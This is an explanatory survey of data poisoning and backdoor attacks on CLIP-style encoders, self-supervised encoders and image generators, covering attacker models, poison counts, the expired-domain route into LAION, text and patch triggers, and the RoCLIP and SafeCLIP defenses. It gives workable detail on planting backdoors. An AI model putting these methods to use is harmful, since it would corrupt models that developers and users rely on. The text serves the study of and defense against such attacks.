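# Poisoning Contrastive, Self-Supervised and Text-to-Image Training

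## What do these models learn from, and who can tamper with it?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) recounts that early attacks targeted classifiers trained on curated, labeled collections, and that attackers often had to make their samples look innocent to the people labeling them. Much of image modeling has since moved to data that no person labels. Encoders such as CLIP learn from web images and the captions beside them, self-supervised encoders learn from images alone, and text-to-image generators learn to draw what a caption describes. Their developers collect hundreds of millions or billions of images from public web pages, and software does nearly all the checking.

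### How CLIP learns from captions

An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that other models use in place of the original. The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, which depends on their directions and ignores their lengths:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

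CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives $N^2$ scores. Only $N$ of these belong to pairs that occurred on a web page. Training raises those and lowers the rest; this is contrastive learning. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ to caption $j$, and $\tau$ for the temperature, a learned number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss is then

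$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$.

Suppose a batch contains three image-caption pairs, of a dog, a car and a beach, and the dog photograph has similarity 0.30 to its own caption, 0.10 to the car caption and 0.20 to the beach caption. At $\tau=0.07$, CLIP's starting value, the model gives the right caption a probability of about 77%, and this term of the loss is about 0.26. The other two images and the three captions each contribute a term in the same way. If somebody has published the dog photograph with the caption "a red car," training pulls the photograph toward that caption, because the loss still treats whatever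 pairing the web page supplied as correct.

The real batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step compared about a billion combinations. Developers mostly use the trained CLIP model in one of two ways. In zero-shot classification, they embed a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for each possible label and choose the label whose caption embedding is closest to the image's. In a linear probe, they freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its outputs.

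### Learning from images alone

Self-supervised encoders have no captions, so their training task has to come from the images. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two augmented views of every image by random cropping, color distortion and blurring. The two views of an image form a matching pair. A batch of $N$ images yields $2N$ views, and training moves each view toward its partner and away from the other $2(N-1)$. The loss has the same form as CLIP's, with a second view in place of the caption.

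SimCLR benefits from large batches because all its non-matching examples come from the current batch. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, had already avoided the need for large batches with MoCo, which keeps a queue of embeddings from earlier batches to use as non-matching examples. A second encoder computes these embeddings, and its weights slowly follow the first encoder's. By default, each update combines 99.9% of the second encoder's old weights with 0.1% of the first encoder's current weights.

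BYOL drops the non-matching examples. One network takes the first view and predicts the output that a slowly updated copy gives for the second. The loss is $2-2\,\mathrm{sim}$, where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity between the prediction and that output. A network that gave every image the same vector would have zero loss but be useless. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, did not see training collapse in this way, and they hypothesized that the extra prediction step and the slowly updated copy prevent it.

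To train masked autoencoders, He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hid about 75% of the patches in each image and had the network reconstruct the missing pixels. This training doesn't involve matching two views of an image, a step that some attacks exploit. DINOv3, a current encoder, combines a view-matching loss with a masked loss that predicts embeddings of the hidden patches rather than their pixels.

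With any of these methods the attacker has no caption to falsify and must work through the images themselves.

### How a generator connects words to pictures

Most of the poisoning research on generators concerns latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion. In the version that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out, a separately trained image encoder first compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, $z$. Training then adds random noise $\epsilon$, in an amount that depends on a randomly drawn step $t$, to get a noisy grid $z_t$. A denoising network receives $z_t$, $t$ and an encoding $c(y)$ of the caption $y$, and learns to predict the noise:

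$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y))\|^2\right]$$

To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise over many steps, and decodes the result into pixels.

The caption enters the network through cross-attention. Each position in the image grid produces a query vector, and each piece of the caption produces a key and a value. At each position, the network compares the query with the keys, and the resulting scores determine how much of each value it mixes in. This is how the word "dog" influences the part of the image where the dog appears. If enough training pairs match "dog" with pictures of cats, the network learns to remove noise in a way that produces a cat when the caption contains "dog".

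Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the denoising network. Many developers instead freeze a text encoder that has already been trained, as in *WaiT for the Signal* (2026), which still feeds captions in through cross-attention. Poisoned captions can then alter only the generator, though the generator still depends on whatever the text encoder learned elsewhere. Some current generators work differently. The one in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) predicts a series of discrete image codes, so a result on Stable Diffusion may not apply to it.

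Developers also start training from different points. Training from scratch begins with random weights and uses the whole dataset. Continued training updates an existing model on newly collected data. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a narrower purpose, sometimes with very little data; ten or twenty pictures are enough to imitate one artist's style. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a study of poisoning against image generators, puts the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion at about $600,000 and notes that versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 each continued from an earlier one. In continued training, the poison has to overwrite an association the model has already learned, but it may make up a larger share of the new data than it would of a full dataset. Attack results from one kind of training therefore need to be tested again in another.

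### How the data gets in

Most large open image-text datasets start with alt-text, the description a web page provides in case an image does not load. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for images with alt-text. They dropped alt-text shorter than five characters and image files smaller than 5 KB. They then used an existing CLIP model to score the similarity between each remaining image and its text, and discarded English pairs scoring below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion.

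Image-only datasets are built in a similar way. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, grouped them automatically by their embeddings, and sampled evenly across the groups to get 1.689 billion.

Pipelines from 2026 filter more heavily. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports cutting roughly 10 billion raw pairs to 1.3 billion, and *MONET* (2026) reports cutting 2.9 billion to 103.8 million. Both also use models to write new captions, which removes an attacker's text but leaves the images unchanged. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) also recaptions images from LAION and another web set, COYO-700M, but keeps original captions with high CLIP scores as an option, because people like to prompt with terms such as "4k" that the captioning model does not produce.

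Filtering can also make a generator worse overall, as it did in an early test for *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026). Extra filters kept 43% of a cleaned LAION set, and the score for rendering text fell from 0.52 to 0.12.

These datasets are too large for anyone to check by hand. At one second per pair, LAION-5B would take one person 185 years without sleep. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, add that inspecting unlabeled images takes about as much work as labeling them, which self-supervised learning was meant to avoid. People do still work on small portions of the data late in the process. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes human experts who set standards for the data used in a final quality-tuning stage, after automatic filters have handled billions of images. These filters miss even some of the content they were built to catch. LAION's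 builders tried to screen out illegal content, but the organization later had to issue a cleaned version after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found, as *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts. Samples that an attacker designs to pass the filters are harder to catch, and Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that nobody intended these cleaning steps as a security mechanism.

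An outsider can publish images with chosen alt-text and hope that a crawler collects them, but buying expired domains is more reliable. LAION-5B is a list of links and captions, and each user downloads the images from the links. When the domain behind a link expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture, while the caption in the list stays the same. Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million image-caption pairs, or of COYO-700M. They looked for signs of such an attack in LAION-400M and a smaller set and found none. Six of the ten datasets they studied have since adopted integrity checks, which compare a fingerprint of each downloaded file with that of the original.

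### Three attackers

The word "poisoning" covers attacks that require very different powers. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, separate data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker compromises the model directly. Model poisoning can usefully be divided again by whether the attacker runs the training or alters a finished model.

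The data-only attacker can add samples but does not control the architecture, the loss, the other data or what others later build on the model. But some useful information is public. A published index lists the links and captions, and open models such as Stable Diffusion let the attacker craft and test samples locally. Shan and colleagues assume access to such an open model, whereas Saha and colleagues assume no knowledge of the victim's architecture or training settings.

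An attacker who controls training might be a company that trains models for others, or the author of a training codebase that others run. This attacker can know everything about the training process and can change the loss. Several early backdoor attacks on diffusion models needed this control, and Shan and colleagues mention one that also poisoned half of the dataset. Its success doesn't show what an attacker who can only publish content on a website could do.

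The last attacker takes a clean, finished encoder, alters its weights and releases the result for download, so no poisoned image has to get past a filter. The attacker has the exact weights but may have to guess what users will do with them. In one attack that Saha and colleagues describe, the attacker deals with this by choosing a downstream task in advance, and needs a substitute set of training images and some example inputs from that task. Sharing poisoned weights is easy to confuse with leaving poisoned data for others to find, because Saha and colleagues' definition of a backdoor attack includes both.

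### What the attacker is after

Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen input. For example, the attacker might want the model to label a particular photograph "basketball" and classify every other image as before. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's label to any image that carries a trigger, such as a small checkerboard patch in the corner. In both cases, results on ordinary tests look normal because those tests contain neither the photograph nor the patch.

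Concept poisoning, which Shan and colleagues aim at image generators, needs no trigger. A user who types "a dog running in snow" gets a cat. The attack isn't meant to be secret, since everyone who uses the word sees the fault. Availability poisoning is meant to make the whole model useless. Shan and colleagues did this too, with 250 separate concept attacks on one model, after which it could no longer produce meaningful images for any prompt.

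### A percentage of what?

Papers usually state the size of an attack as a poisoning rate, which is the share of some larger set that is poisoned. The rate depends heavily on which set is used. Saha and colleagues put a trigger on about 650 images, which was half of the images in one category and 0.5% of their 100-category dataset, and would have been 0.05% of the full ImageNet collection of 1.3 million. Carlini and Terzis used 3 million captioned images, so 300 poisoned pairs are 0.01% of their dataset and three are 0.0001%.

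The table divides the same 1,000 poisoned images by a different total in each row. The "fantasy" row uses a count by Shan and colleagues, who found the word in 0.04% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-pair subset of LAION. The last row is hypothetical.

| Set used as the denominator | Size | Rate for 1,000 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 0.000017% |
| LAION-Aesthetic | 600 million | 0.00017% |
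| LAION-400M | about 400 million | 0.00025% |
| Conceptual Captions | 3 million | 0.03% |
| LAION-Aesthetic pairs that mention "fantasy" | 240,000 | 0.4% |
| A fine-tuning set | 10,000 | 10% |

For an attack on one concept, the "fantasy" row is the most informative, because the poison competes mainly with clean images of that concept. Most concepts have relatively few images, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. In a set of 600 million images, more than 92% of the concepts they counted had fewer than 240,000 each. The whole-dataset rate is more useful for working out what an attacker would have to buy or publish.

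Filtering also changes the poisoning rate. If 1,000 poisoned pairs all survived a cut like the one in *Mage-Flow*, from 10 billion pairs to 1.3 billion, their share of the data would rise almost eightfold without further effort from the attacker. The rate also doesn't reflect how often the model sees each sample. Radford and colleagues trained for 32 epochs, so a single poisoned pair in their data would have entered the loss 32 times.

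## How few image-caption pairs does it take to poison CLIP?

Three false pairs among 3 million can be enough to make CLIP mislabel a chosen photograph. Carlini and Terzis showed this in 2021, succeeding in 40% of attempts. They assumed an attacker who can only add training data. Their study was the first on poisoning models that learn from images and captions together, and later researchers have mostly used variations of their method.

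### One image, many captions

Suppose an attacker wants CLIP to label a particular photograph of a dog "basketball." The attacker begins with a caption set, a list of texts about basketball. Carlini and Terzis built theirs in two ways. First, they searched the training data for captions containing the word. Some of the results were misleading, such as a description of a hoop with no net on a rural house, but most were good enough for the attack to work. Second, they used the 80 caption templates that CLIP's developers use for zero-shot classification, such as "a photo of a basketball." The second method assumes that the attacker knows how people will query the model.

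The attacker then pairs the photograph $x'$ with every caption $c$ in the set and adds the pairs to the training data:

$$P=\{(x',c):c\in\text{caption set}\}$$

Pairing copies of one image with twenty captions makes twenty poisoned pairs. These are dirty-label poisons, meaning a person could see that the caption does not match the image. Automatic cleaning may remove exact duplicates, but adding a little random noise to each copy avoids this. Carlini and Terzis found that the noise did not weaken the attack.

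A false label directly trains an ordinary classifier to give the wrong answer. CLIP has no fixed labels, so the attacker can only try to move the photograph's embedding and hope that this causes a later misclassification. The attacker wants training to bring the mismatched image and caption together by changing the image encoder, but training can equally do so by changing the text encoder, which leaves the photograph's embedding where it was.

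Varied captions make the image encoder the easier one to change, and a rough calculation shows why. Write the embedding of caption $k$ as $b+e_k$, where $b$ is what all the captions share and $e_k$ is peculiar to that caption. Leaving aside normalization and the non-matching pairs, $K$ poisoned pairs pull the photograph's embedding in the direction

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(b+e_k)=Kb+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k$$

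The parts specific to each caption point in different directions and partly cancel, while the shared part adds up. The photograph's embedding therefore moves mainly toward "basketball" in general and ends up close to basketball captions the attacker never used, including those a user later writes for zero-shot classification. To fit the same pairs by changing the text encoder instead, training would have to move $K$ different captions toward a dog, while the real basketball photographs in the dataset pull similar captions away from it.

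### From one image to any image with a patch

To plant a backdoor, the attacker uses a different photograph in each poisoned pair and puts the same small patch on all of them. With $x_i\oplus p$ standing for photograph $i$ with patch $p$ on top, the poisoned set becomes

$$P=\{(x_i\oplus p,\,c):c\in\text{caption set}\}$$

The photographs are unrelated to basketball and share only the patch, so nothing else in them predicts the captions. Carlini and Terzis used a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard on 224 × 224 pixel images, which covers about half a percent of the area. For these experiments they took captions only from the training data, so the attacker did not need to know the templates.

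Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, later tested which encoder carries such a backdoor. They reproduced the attack on a pretrained CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder (a vision transformer) and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Then they replaced one encoder at a time with a clean copy. With the poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, more than 99.9% of patched images got the attacker's label. With a clean image encoder and the poisoned text encoder, 9.9% did, no more than with two clean encoders. Both results are what we would expect from the argument about varied captions.

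An attacker can also leave the captions unchanged. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a study of defenses, tests a variant that adds the trigger to 1,500 images whose real captions mention bananas. These are clean-label poisons because each caption matches its image. The model can still learn to associate the trigger with the word.

### How often the attacks worked

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch for 30 epochs, with a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) as the image encoder. They used two sets of captioned web images, Conceptual Captions, with 3 million pairs, and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. For each targeted attack, they randomly chose a photograph and one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. The attack success rate is the share of 32 trained models that assigned the photograph to the chosen category.

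Zero-shot classification attacks succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs in Conceptual Captions, and 20% of the time with 15 in YFCC. In both cases, the poisoning rate was one pair in a million. Carlini and Terzis note that an earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, which trains on a mix of labeled and unlabeled data, needed a rate a thousand times higher. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary images.

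Backdoors took about a hundred times as much poison as targeted poisoning. With 300 patched images in Conceptual Captions, or 0.01%, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification, though it sometimes failed against a linear probe on the same encoder. Backdoors probably need more poison because they have to work on photographs the model has never seen, while targeted poisoning only requires the model to memorize one image that it sees during training.

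Other researchers have since had more success with the same two attacks. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes a ResNet-50 CLIP model trained from scratch for 24 epochs on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. With 50 false captions for each of 16 photographs, the model mislabeled 15 of the photographs (93.75%). With 150 patched images in the training data, it gave the attacker's label to 78% of patched test images. The researchers attribute part of the increase to the smaller dataset. They trained only one model for the test, so these percentages don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

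### Measuring a backdoor by similarity

Each model trained on Conceptual Captions took roughly 100 hours of GPU time, and a model can hold only one backdoor in this test, so Carlini and Terzis could not afford 32 models for every setting they wanted to try. They looked for a measure that varies less between training runs. Two random natural images typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in their model. After poisoning at 0.01%, two random images that both carried the patch had a similarity of 0.78. The backdoor z-score expresses this gap in standard deviations:

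$$z=\frac{\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(f(u\oplus p),f(v\oplus p))-\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(f(u),f(v))}{\sigma}$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, the bars are averages over pairs of images $u$ and $v$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of similarity among natural pairs. The gap of 0.68 was about five standard deviations, so $\sigma$ is about 0.14. The paper's printed formula divides by the variance instead, but that would give a score above 30, and the paper reports scores around 5.

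Carlini and Terzis found that the chance of two images getting the same label rises exponentially with their similarity, so a high z-score means that patched images will tend to get the same label whatever else they show. The z-score doesn't identify that label, so a high score is slightly weaker evidence than a high attack success rate, but eight models per setting were enough to measure it.

With only 75 poisoned images, a patch that was always in the upper left corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while patches in random positions gave nearly zero. Above about 300 images, random placement gave the stronger backdoor. That backdoor was also easier to use, because it worked wherever the patch appeared in a test image.

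With 75 poisoned images, a 2 × 2 patch failed, a 4 × 4 patch began to work, and a 16 × 16 patch was clearly better. Patches larger than 16 × 16 brought no significant gain, and 32 × 32 may have been slightly worse.

Larger models were easier to attack. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. One with 5 million sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and one with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. This trend is bad for defenders because developers generally want bigger models, but the tests covered only small ones.

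### The same attack on 400 million pairs

Conceptual Captions is less than 1% the size of the original CLIP's training data. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried targeted poisoning on LAION-400M. They also made the attacker's job harder, because their attacker buys expired domains and so controls the images but not the captions.

The attacker can still build a caption set by choosing among the captions already in the data. For each of ten ImageNet categories, Carlini and colleagues found 1,000 captions that contained the category's name and belonged to images on domains for sale, keeping the total price of the domains under $1,000. Then, in a local copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture.

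Carlini and colleagues trained one ViT-B/32 model from scratch for 32 epochs, and it gave six of the ten target pictures the attacker's label, a success rate of 60%. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 26% to 88%. Each picture's 1,000 copies made up 0.00025% of the data. (The paper's appendix gives a figure ten times smaller, which does not fit 1,000 images out of 408 million.) The same model also contained ten attacks on an image safety filter, so up to 20,000 of its training images were poisoned. Even so, the experiment shows that a dataset of this size does not by itself prevent the attack. They tried only 1,000 copies per picture, so the experiment doesn't show how few would be enough. They also did not test a patch backdoor at this scale.

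### Attacks on image search and the text encoder

A text-to-image retrieval system embeds a text query and returns the images with the closest embeddings. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, tried to make such a system return the wrong kind of image. They fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/32 CLIP model for ten epochs on about 161,000 pairs from two captioned photo collections, Flickr30k and PASCAL. They added 125 pairs (0.08%) that matched captions about sheep with pictures of airplanes.

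Afterwards, an airplane appeared in the top five results for 86% of new captions about sheep, compared with 9% of randomly chosen captions. The airplane pictures were also new to the model. When the attackers promoted one particular airplane picture instead, it reached the top five for 93% of sheep queries. A similar attack on the COCO dataset used 1,420 poisoned pairs (0.24%) to link captions about boats to pictures of dogs. It was weaker, with a dog appearing in the top ten for 52% of boat queries, compared with 12% for random captions.

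Yang and colleagues then froze one encoder at a time during fine-tuning and found that the attack worked through either encoder alone. Over five runs of the sheep attack, the highest-ranked airplane had an average rank of 2.4 with both encoders trainable, 2.8 with only the image encoder and 3.8 with only the text encoder. However, training only the text encoder put an airplane in first place for 25% of queries, compared with 13% when training only the image encoder. It is less clear which encoder changes more when both are trained. The image embeddings shifted further in the main experiment, but the text embeddings shifted further in five repeated runs.

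A text encoder can also learn a trigger. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) paired each of 20 boat pictures with five captions about other things, and added the meaningless word "zx" to every caption. They trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model from scratch for ten epochs on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, plus the 100 poisoned pairs. When they added "zx" to ordinary COCO captions and used them as queries, the model ranked a boat picture first 93% of the time, compared with 0.4% for an unpoisoned model. With the sentence "Please return high-quality results" as the trigger and 50 boat pictures, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. When they trained on a million pairs from YFCC instead, success fell to 71% for the word and 79% for the sentence.

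Yao and colleagues also improved the captions for targeted poisoning. A caption about a girl leaning on a refrigerator pulls the target image partly toward pictures of girls, and with a small caption set, such unrelated effects don't fully cancel out. Good captions can also be scarce. In a sample of a million pairs, more than half of ImageNet's categories had too few for an attack that uses 30. The researchers therefore chose captions whose background suits the target, such as a refrigerator in a kitchen, and used a text generator to produce more of them. With 35 captions per image on Conceptual Captions, they got 23 of 24 images mislabeled (96%), compared with 62.5% for the method of Yang and colleagues.

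The text triggers may not carry over to other training setups. When Xiang and colleagues reproduced Yao and colleagues' attack on a pretrained ViT-B/32 model, they found no stable backdoor in either encoder, and the attack succeeded about 0.1% of the time for every combination of clean and poisoned parts. The results may differ because Yao and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while the pretrained model already had associations that the poison had to overwrite. Xiang and colleagues did succeed with an attack that updates the text encoder directly, after which a triggered query returned the attacker's target first every time. That attack requires control over training, which someone who only publishes captions does not have.

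### Does the count or the fraction matter?

An attack gets harder as datasets grow if it needs a fixed share of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of samples. Carlini and Terzis tested this by shrinking Conceptual Captions while keeping the number of patched images the same. With 300 patched images, the z-score hardly changed between 50,000 and 3 million training pairs, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, the backdoor stayed effective up to 1 million pairs and weakened at 2 and 3 million. Within this range, the number of patched images mattered far more than their share, provided there were enough of them, and the number needed seems to rise somewhat with the size of the dataset.

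The table lists the main results. Every model except Yang and colleagues' was trained from scratch. For targeted poisoning, the table gives the number of poisoned pairs per target.

| Source | Attack | Image encoder | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Targeted | ResNet-50 | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% of models |
| Carlini and Terzis | Targeted | ResNet-50 | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% of models |
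| Carlini and colleagues | Targeted, fixed captions | ViT-B/32 | 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 6 of 10 images |
| Yao and colleagues | Targeted, improved captions | ResNet-50 | 1 million | 35 | 0.0035% | 23 of 24 images |
| *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* | Targeted | ResNet-50 | 1 million | 50 | 0.005% | 15 of 16 images |
| Carlini and Terzis | Patch backdoor | ResNet-50 | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | About 50%, zero-shot |
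| *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* | Patch backdoor | ResNet-50 | 1 million | 150 | 0.015% | 78% of patched images |
| Yao and colleagues | Word trigger | ResNet-50 | 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | 93% of queries, first result |
| Yang and colleagues | Sheep queries return airplanes | ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | 161,000 | 125 | 0.08% | 86% of queries, top five |

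These figures can't be plotted on a single curve. Some are counts of trained models, while others are counts of images within one model or of search queries, and requiring first place in a list of results is stricter than requiring a place in the top five. Training ran for 10 to 32 epochs, which changes how often each poisoned pair entered the loss. The number of attacks in each model also ranged from one to many.

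Even the two most similar results are hard to interpret. When Carlini and Terzis went from 3 million pairs to 15 million, they kept the poisoned share the same and used five times as many poisoned pairs, yet the attack succeeded half as often. Neither the higher count nor the unchanged share explains the drop. With 32 models per dataset, chance could account for part of it. Some of it is probably also due to YFCC, the larger dataset, being noisier. Yao and colleagues also needed more poisoned samples on YFCC (75 to 250) than on Conceptual Captions (50 to 75) to get a boat into the top five results for over 80% of triggered queries.

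Yao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping the share of poisoned samples fixed while the dataset grew. The attack's success rose quickly until there were enough poisoned samples, then leveled off. It would have stayed level throughout if only the share mattered, so this result again favors the count over the share. Language models behave similarly, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

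The answer is less clear for fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 0.24% and cut COCO to a half and then a quarter of its size, which reduced the poison from 1,420 pairs to about 355. The attack's success didn't depend on the size of the dataset. Either the share matters in fine-tuning rather than the number of pairs, or 355 pairs were already more than enough. A test with far fewer pairs would distinguish these explanations.

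The amount of clean data about the target may also matter. When Yang and colleagues tried every combination of 20 categories, attacks that aimed to return pictures of people did noticeably worse than the others. They found many people in images filed under other categories, such as chairs and monitors, so more clean examples counteracted the poison than the labels suggested. But when Carlini and Terzis shrank the dataset, 300 patched images worked equally well at every size, even though the number of clean pairs about any one subject would have varied about sixtyfold. Clean data may therefore weaken an attack mainly when poison is scarce, or when a pretrained model already knows the subject well.

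## Can CLIP be protected during training or repaired afterwards?

Developers can try to stop an image-text model from learning false pairings while it trains. After training, they or anyone who downloads the model can try to remove the false pairings it has learned. Methods of both kinds have cut the success rate of simple patch attacks from nearly 100% to a few percent or less. Attackers have since designed triggers to survive repair, and most fine-tuning defenses barely affect the newest of these.

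### Training on a different caption

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* introduced RoCLIP, which relies on CLIP learning false pairs more slowly than true ones. A dataset may contain thousands of dog photographs with captions about dogs, which all push the weights in a similar direction. A dog photograph with a caption about basketball lacks this reinforcement, so early in training its embedding is still some way from those of basketball captions.

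RoCLIP keeps a pool $\mathcal{P}$ of recent caption embeddings, equal in number to 2% of the dataset. In every third epoch, it ignores each image's own caption and trains on the closest one in the pool. For an image with embedding $z_i$, that caption is

$$\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\|z_i-p\|$$

A clean dog photograph usually gets another caption about dogs, so the model still learns a correct association. The poisoned photograph gets either a caption about dogs or an unrelated one, so its link to basketball stays weak. In the remaining epochs, RoCLIP uses the original captions, but it randomly crops and recolors the images and replaces, swaps or deletes words in the captions.

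In its developers' test on 1 million pairs, RoCLIP reduced the number of mislabeled target photographs from 15 of 16 to 2, and the patch backdoor's success rate from 78% to 0%. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 9.6% to 6.6% on ImageNet and from 34.9% to 30.1% on CIFAR-10, while linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Using the pool in every second epoch stopped all 16 targeted attacks, even with 0.5% of the data poisoned, but reduced zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 21.3%.

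Much of the protection came from the cropping, recoloring and rewording. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, these changes alone cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5% and of the patch attack from 42% to 0.3%. Adding the pool brought both rates to zero but lowered linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 67.1%.

### Sorting safe pairs from risky ones

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman later looked for a defense that reduces accuracy less than their earlier one. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2024) found that when 0.01% of the data is poisoned, one epoch of ordinary training makes poisoned pairs indistinguishable from clean ones. Their method, SafeCLIP, therefore sorts the pairs before ordinary training starts.

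For the first five epochs, SafeCLIP trains the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions. This moves dog photographs closer to other dog photographs and basketball captions closer to other basketball captions, but it doesn't pull a dog photograph toward a basketball caption, even if an attacker has paired them. SafeCLIP then makes one pass over all the pairs with the usual CLIP loss, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This roughly connects the large groups, such as dog photographs and dog captions, and leaves most poisoned pairs with low similarity.

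Next, SafeCLIP fits two overlapping bell curves to the similarity scores. A pair enters the safe set only if its probability of belonging to the curve with the higher average similarity exceeds 90%. About 11% of a million pairs passed, and the poisoning rate in this set was about 0.0004%, compared with 0.05% in the full data. SafeCLIP then applies the CLIP loss only to safe pairs and continues to train on the images and captions of risky pairs separately. After each epoch, it ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

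In training on 3 million image-text pairs, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0%, of attacks using a visible patch from 100% to 0%, and of attacks using a faint pattern blended over the whole image from 100% to 0.3%. Averaged over ten test datasets, its zero-shot accuracy was 0.9 percentage points higher than ordinary CLIP's, and its linear-probe accuracy was 0.5 points higher. RoCLIP scored 9.7 and 8.3 points lower than ordinary CLIP on the same two measures, but it trained for 24 epochs while the other models trained for 48, so shorter training may explain part of the gap. SafeCLIP adds about 30% to training time.

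The sorting works less well when more of the data is poisoned, and at a rate of 0.5% it no longer separated most of the poisoned pairs. Known attacks on large datasets need far less poison than that, but an attacker could easily reach 0.5% in a small fine-tuning set.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman also considered attackers who know about SafeCLIP. One puts a trigger on correctly captioned images of the target category, hoping that the image-only training will learn it. With 0.15% of the data poisoned this way, SafeCLIP put 94.5% of the triggered images in the risky set, and the attack never succeeded against a linear probe. The researchers also gave an argument for dismissing an attack that uses blends of two images, but they did not test it.

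### Can a filter find the poison first?

Filtering the data before training would be simpler, but the obvious filters have worked badly. RoCLIP's developers tried discarding pairs with low image-text similarity, a method that Yang, He and colleagues had proposed in 2022 for fine-tuning data. They measured similarity with the model they were training, after one epoch, and used their knowledge of which pairs were poisoned to set a threshold that removed 75% of them. With 0.005% of the data poisoned, this also discarded 16% of the clean pairs, and the targeted attack still succeeded more than half the time. With 0.1% poisoned, it would have discarded 98% of the clean pairs. A separate CLIP model known to be clean might filter better, but the defender would first have to obtain one.

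*CleanCLIP* tests a different filter, Anti-Backdoor Learning, which tries to identify poisoned samples during training and make the model unlearn them. The filter found 65% of 1,500 patched pairs when the captions were false, but only 3 of 1,500 when the captions matched the images. The backdoor succeeded more than 99% of the time with false captions and 88% with matching ones.

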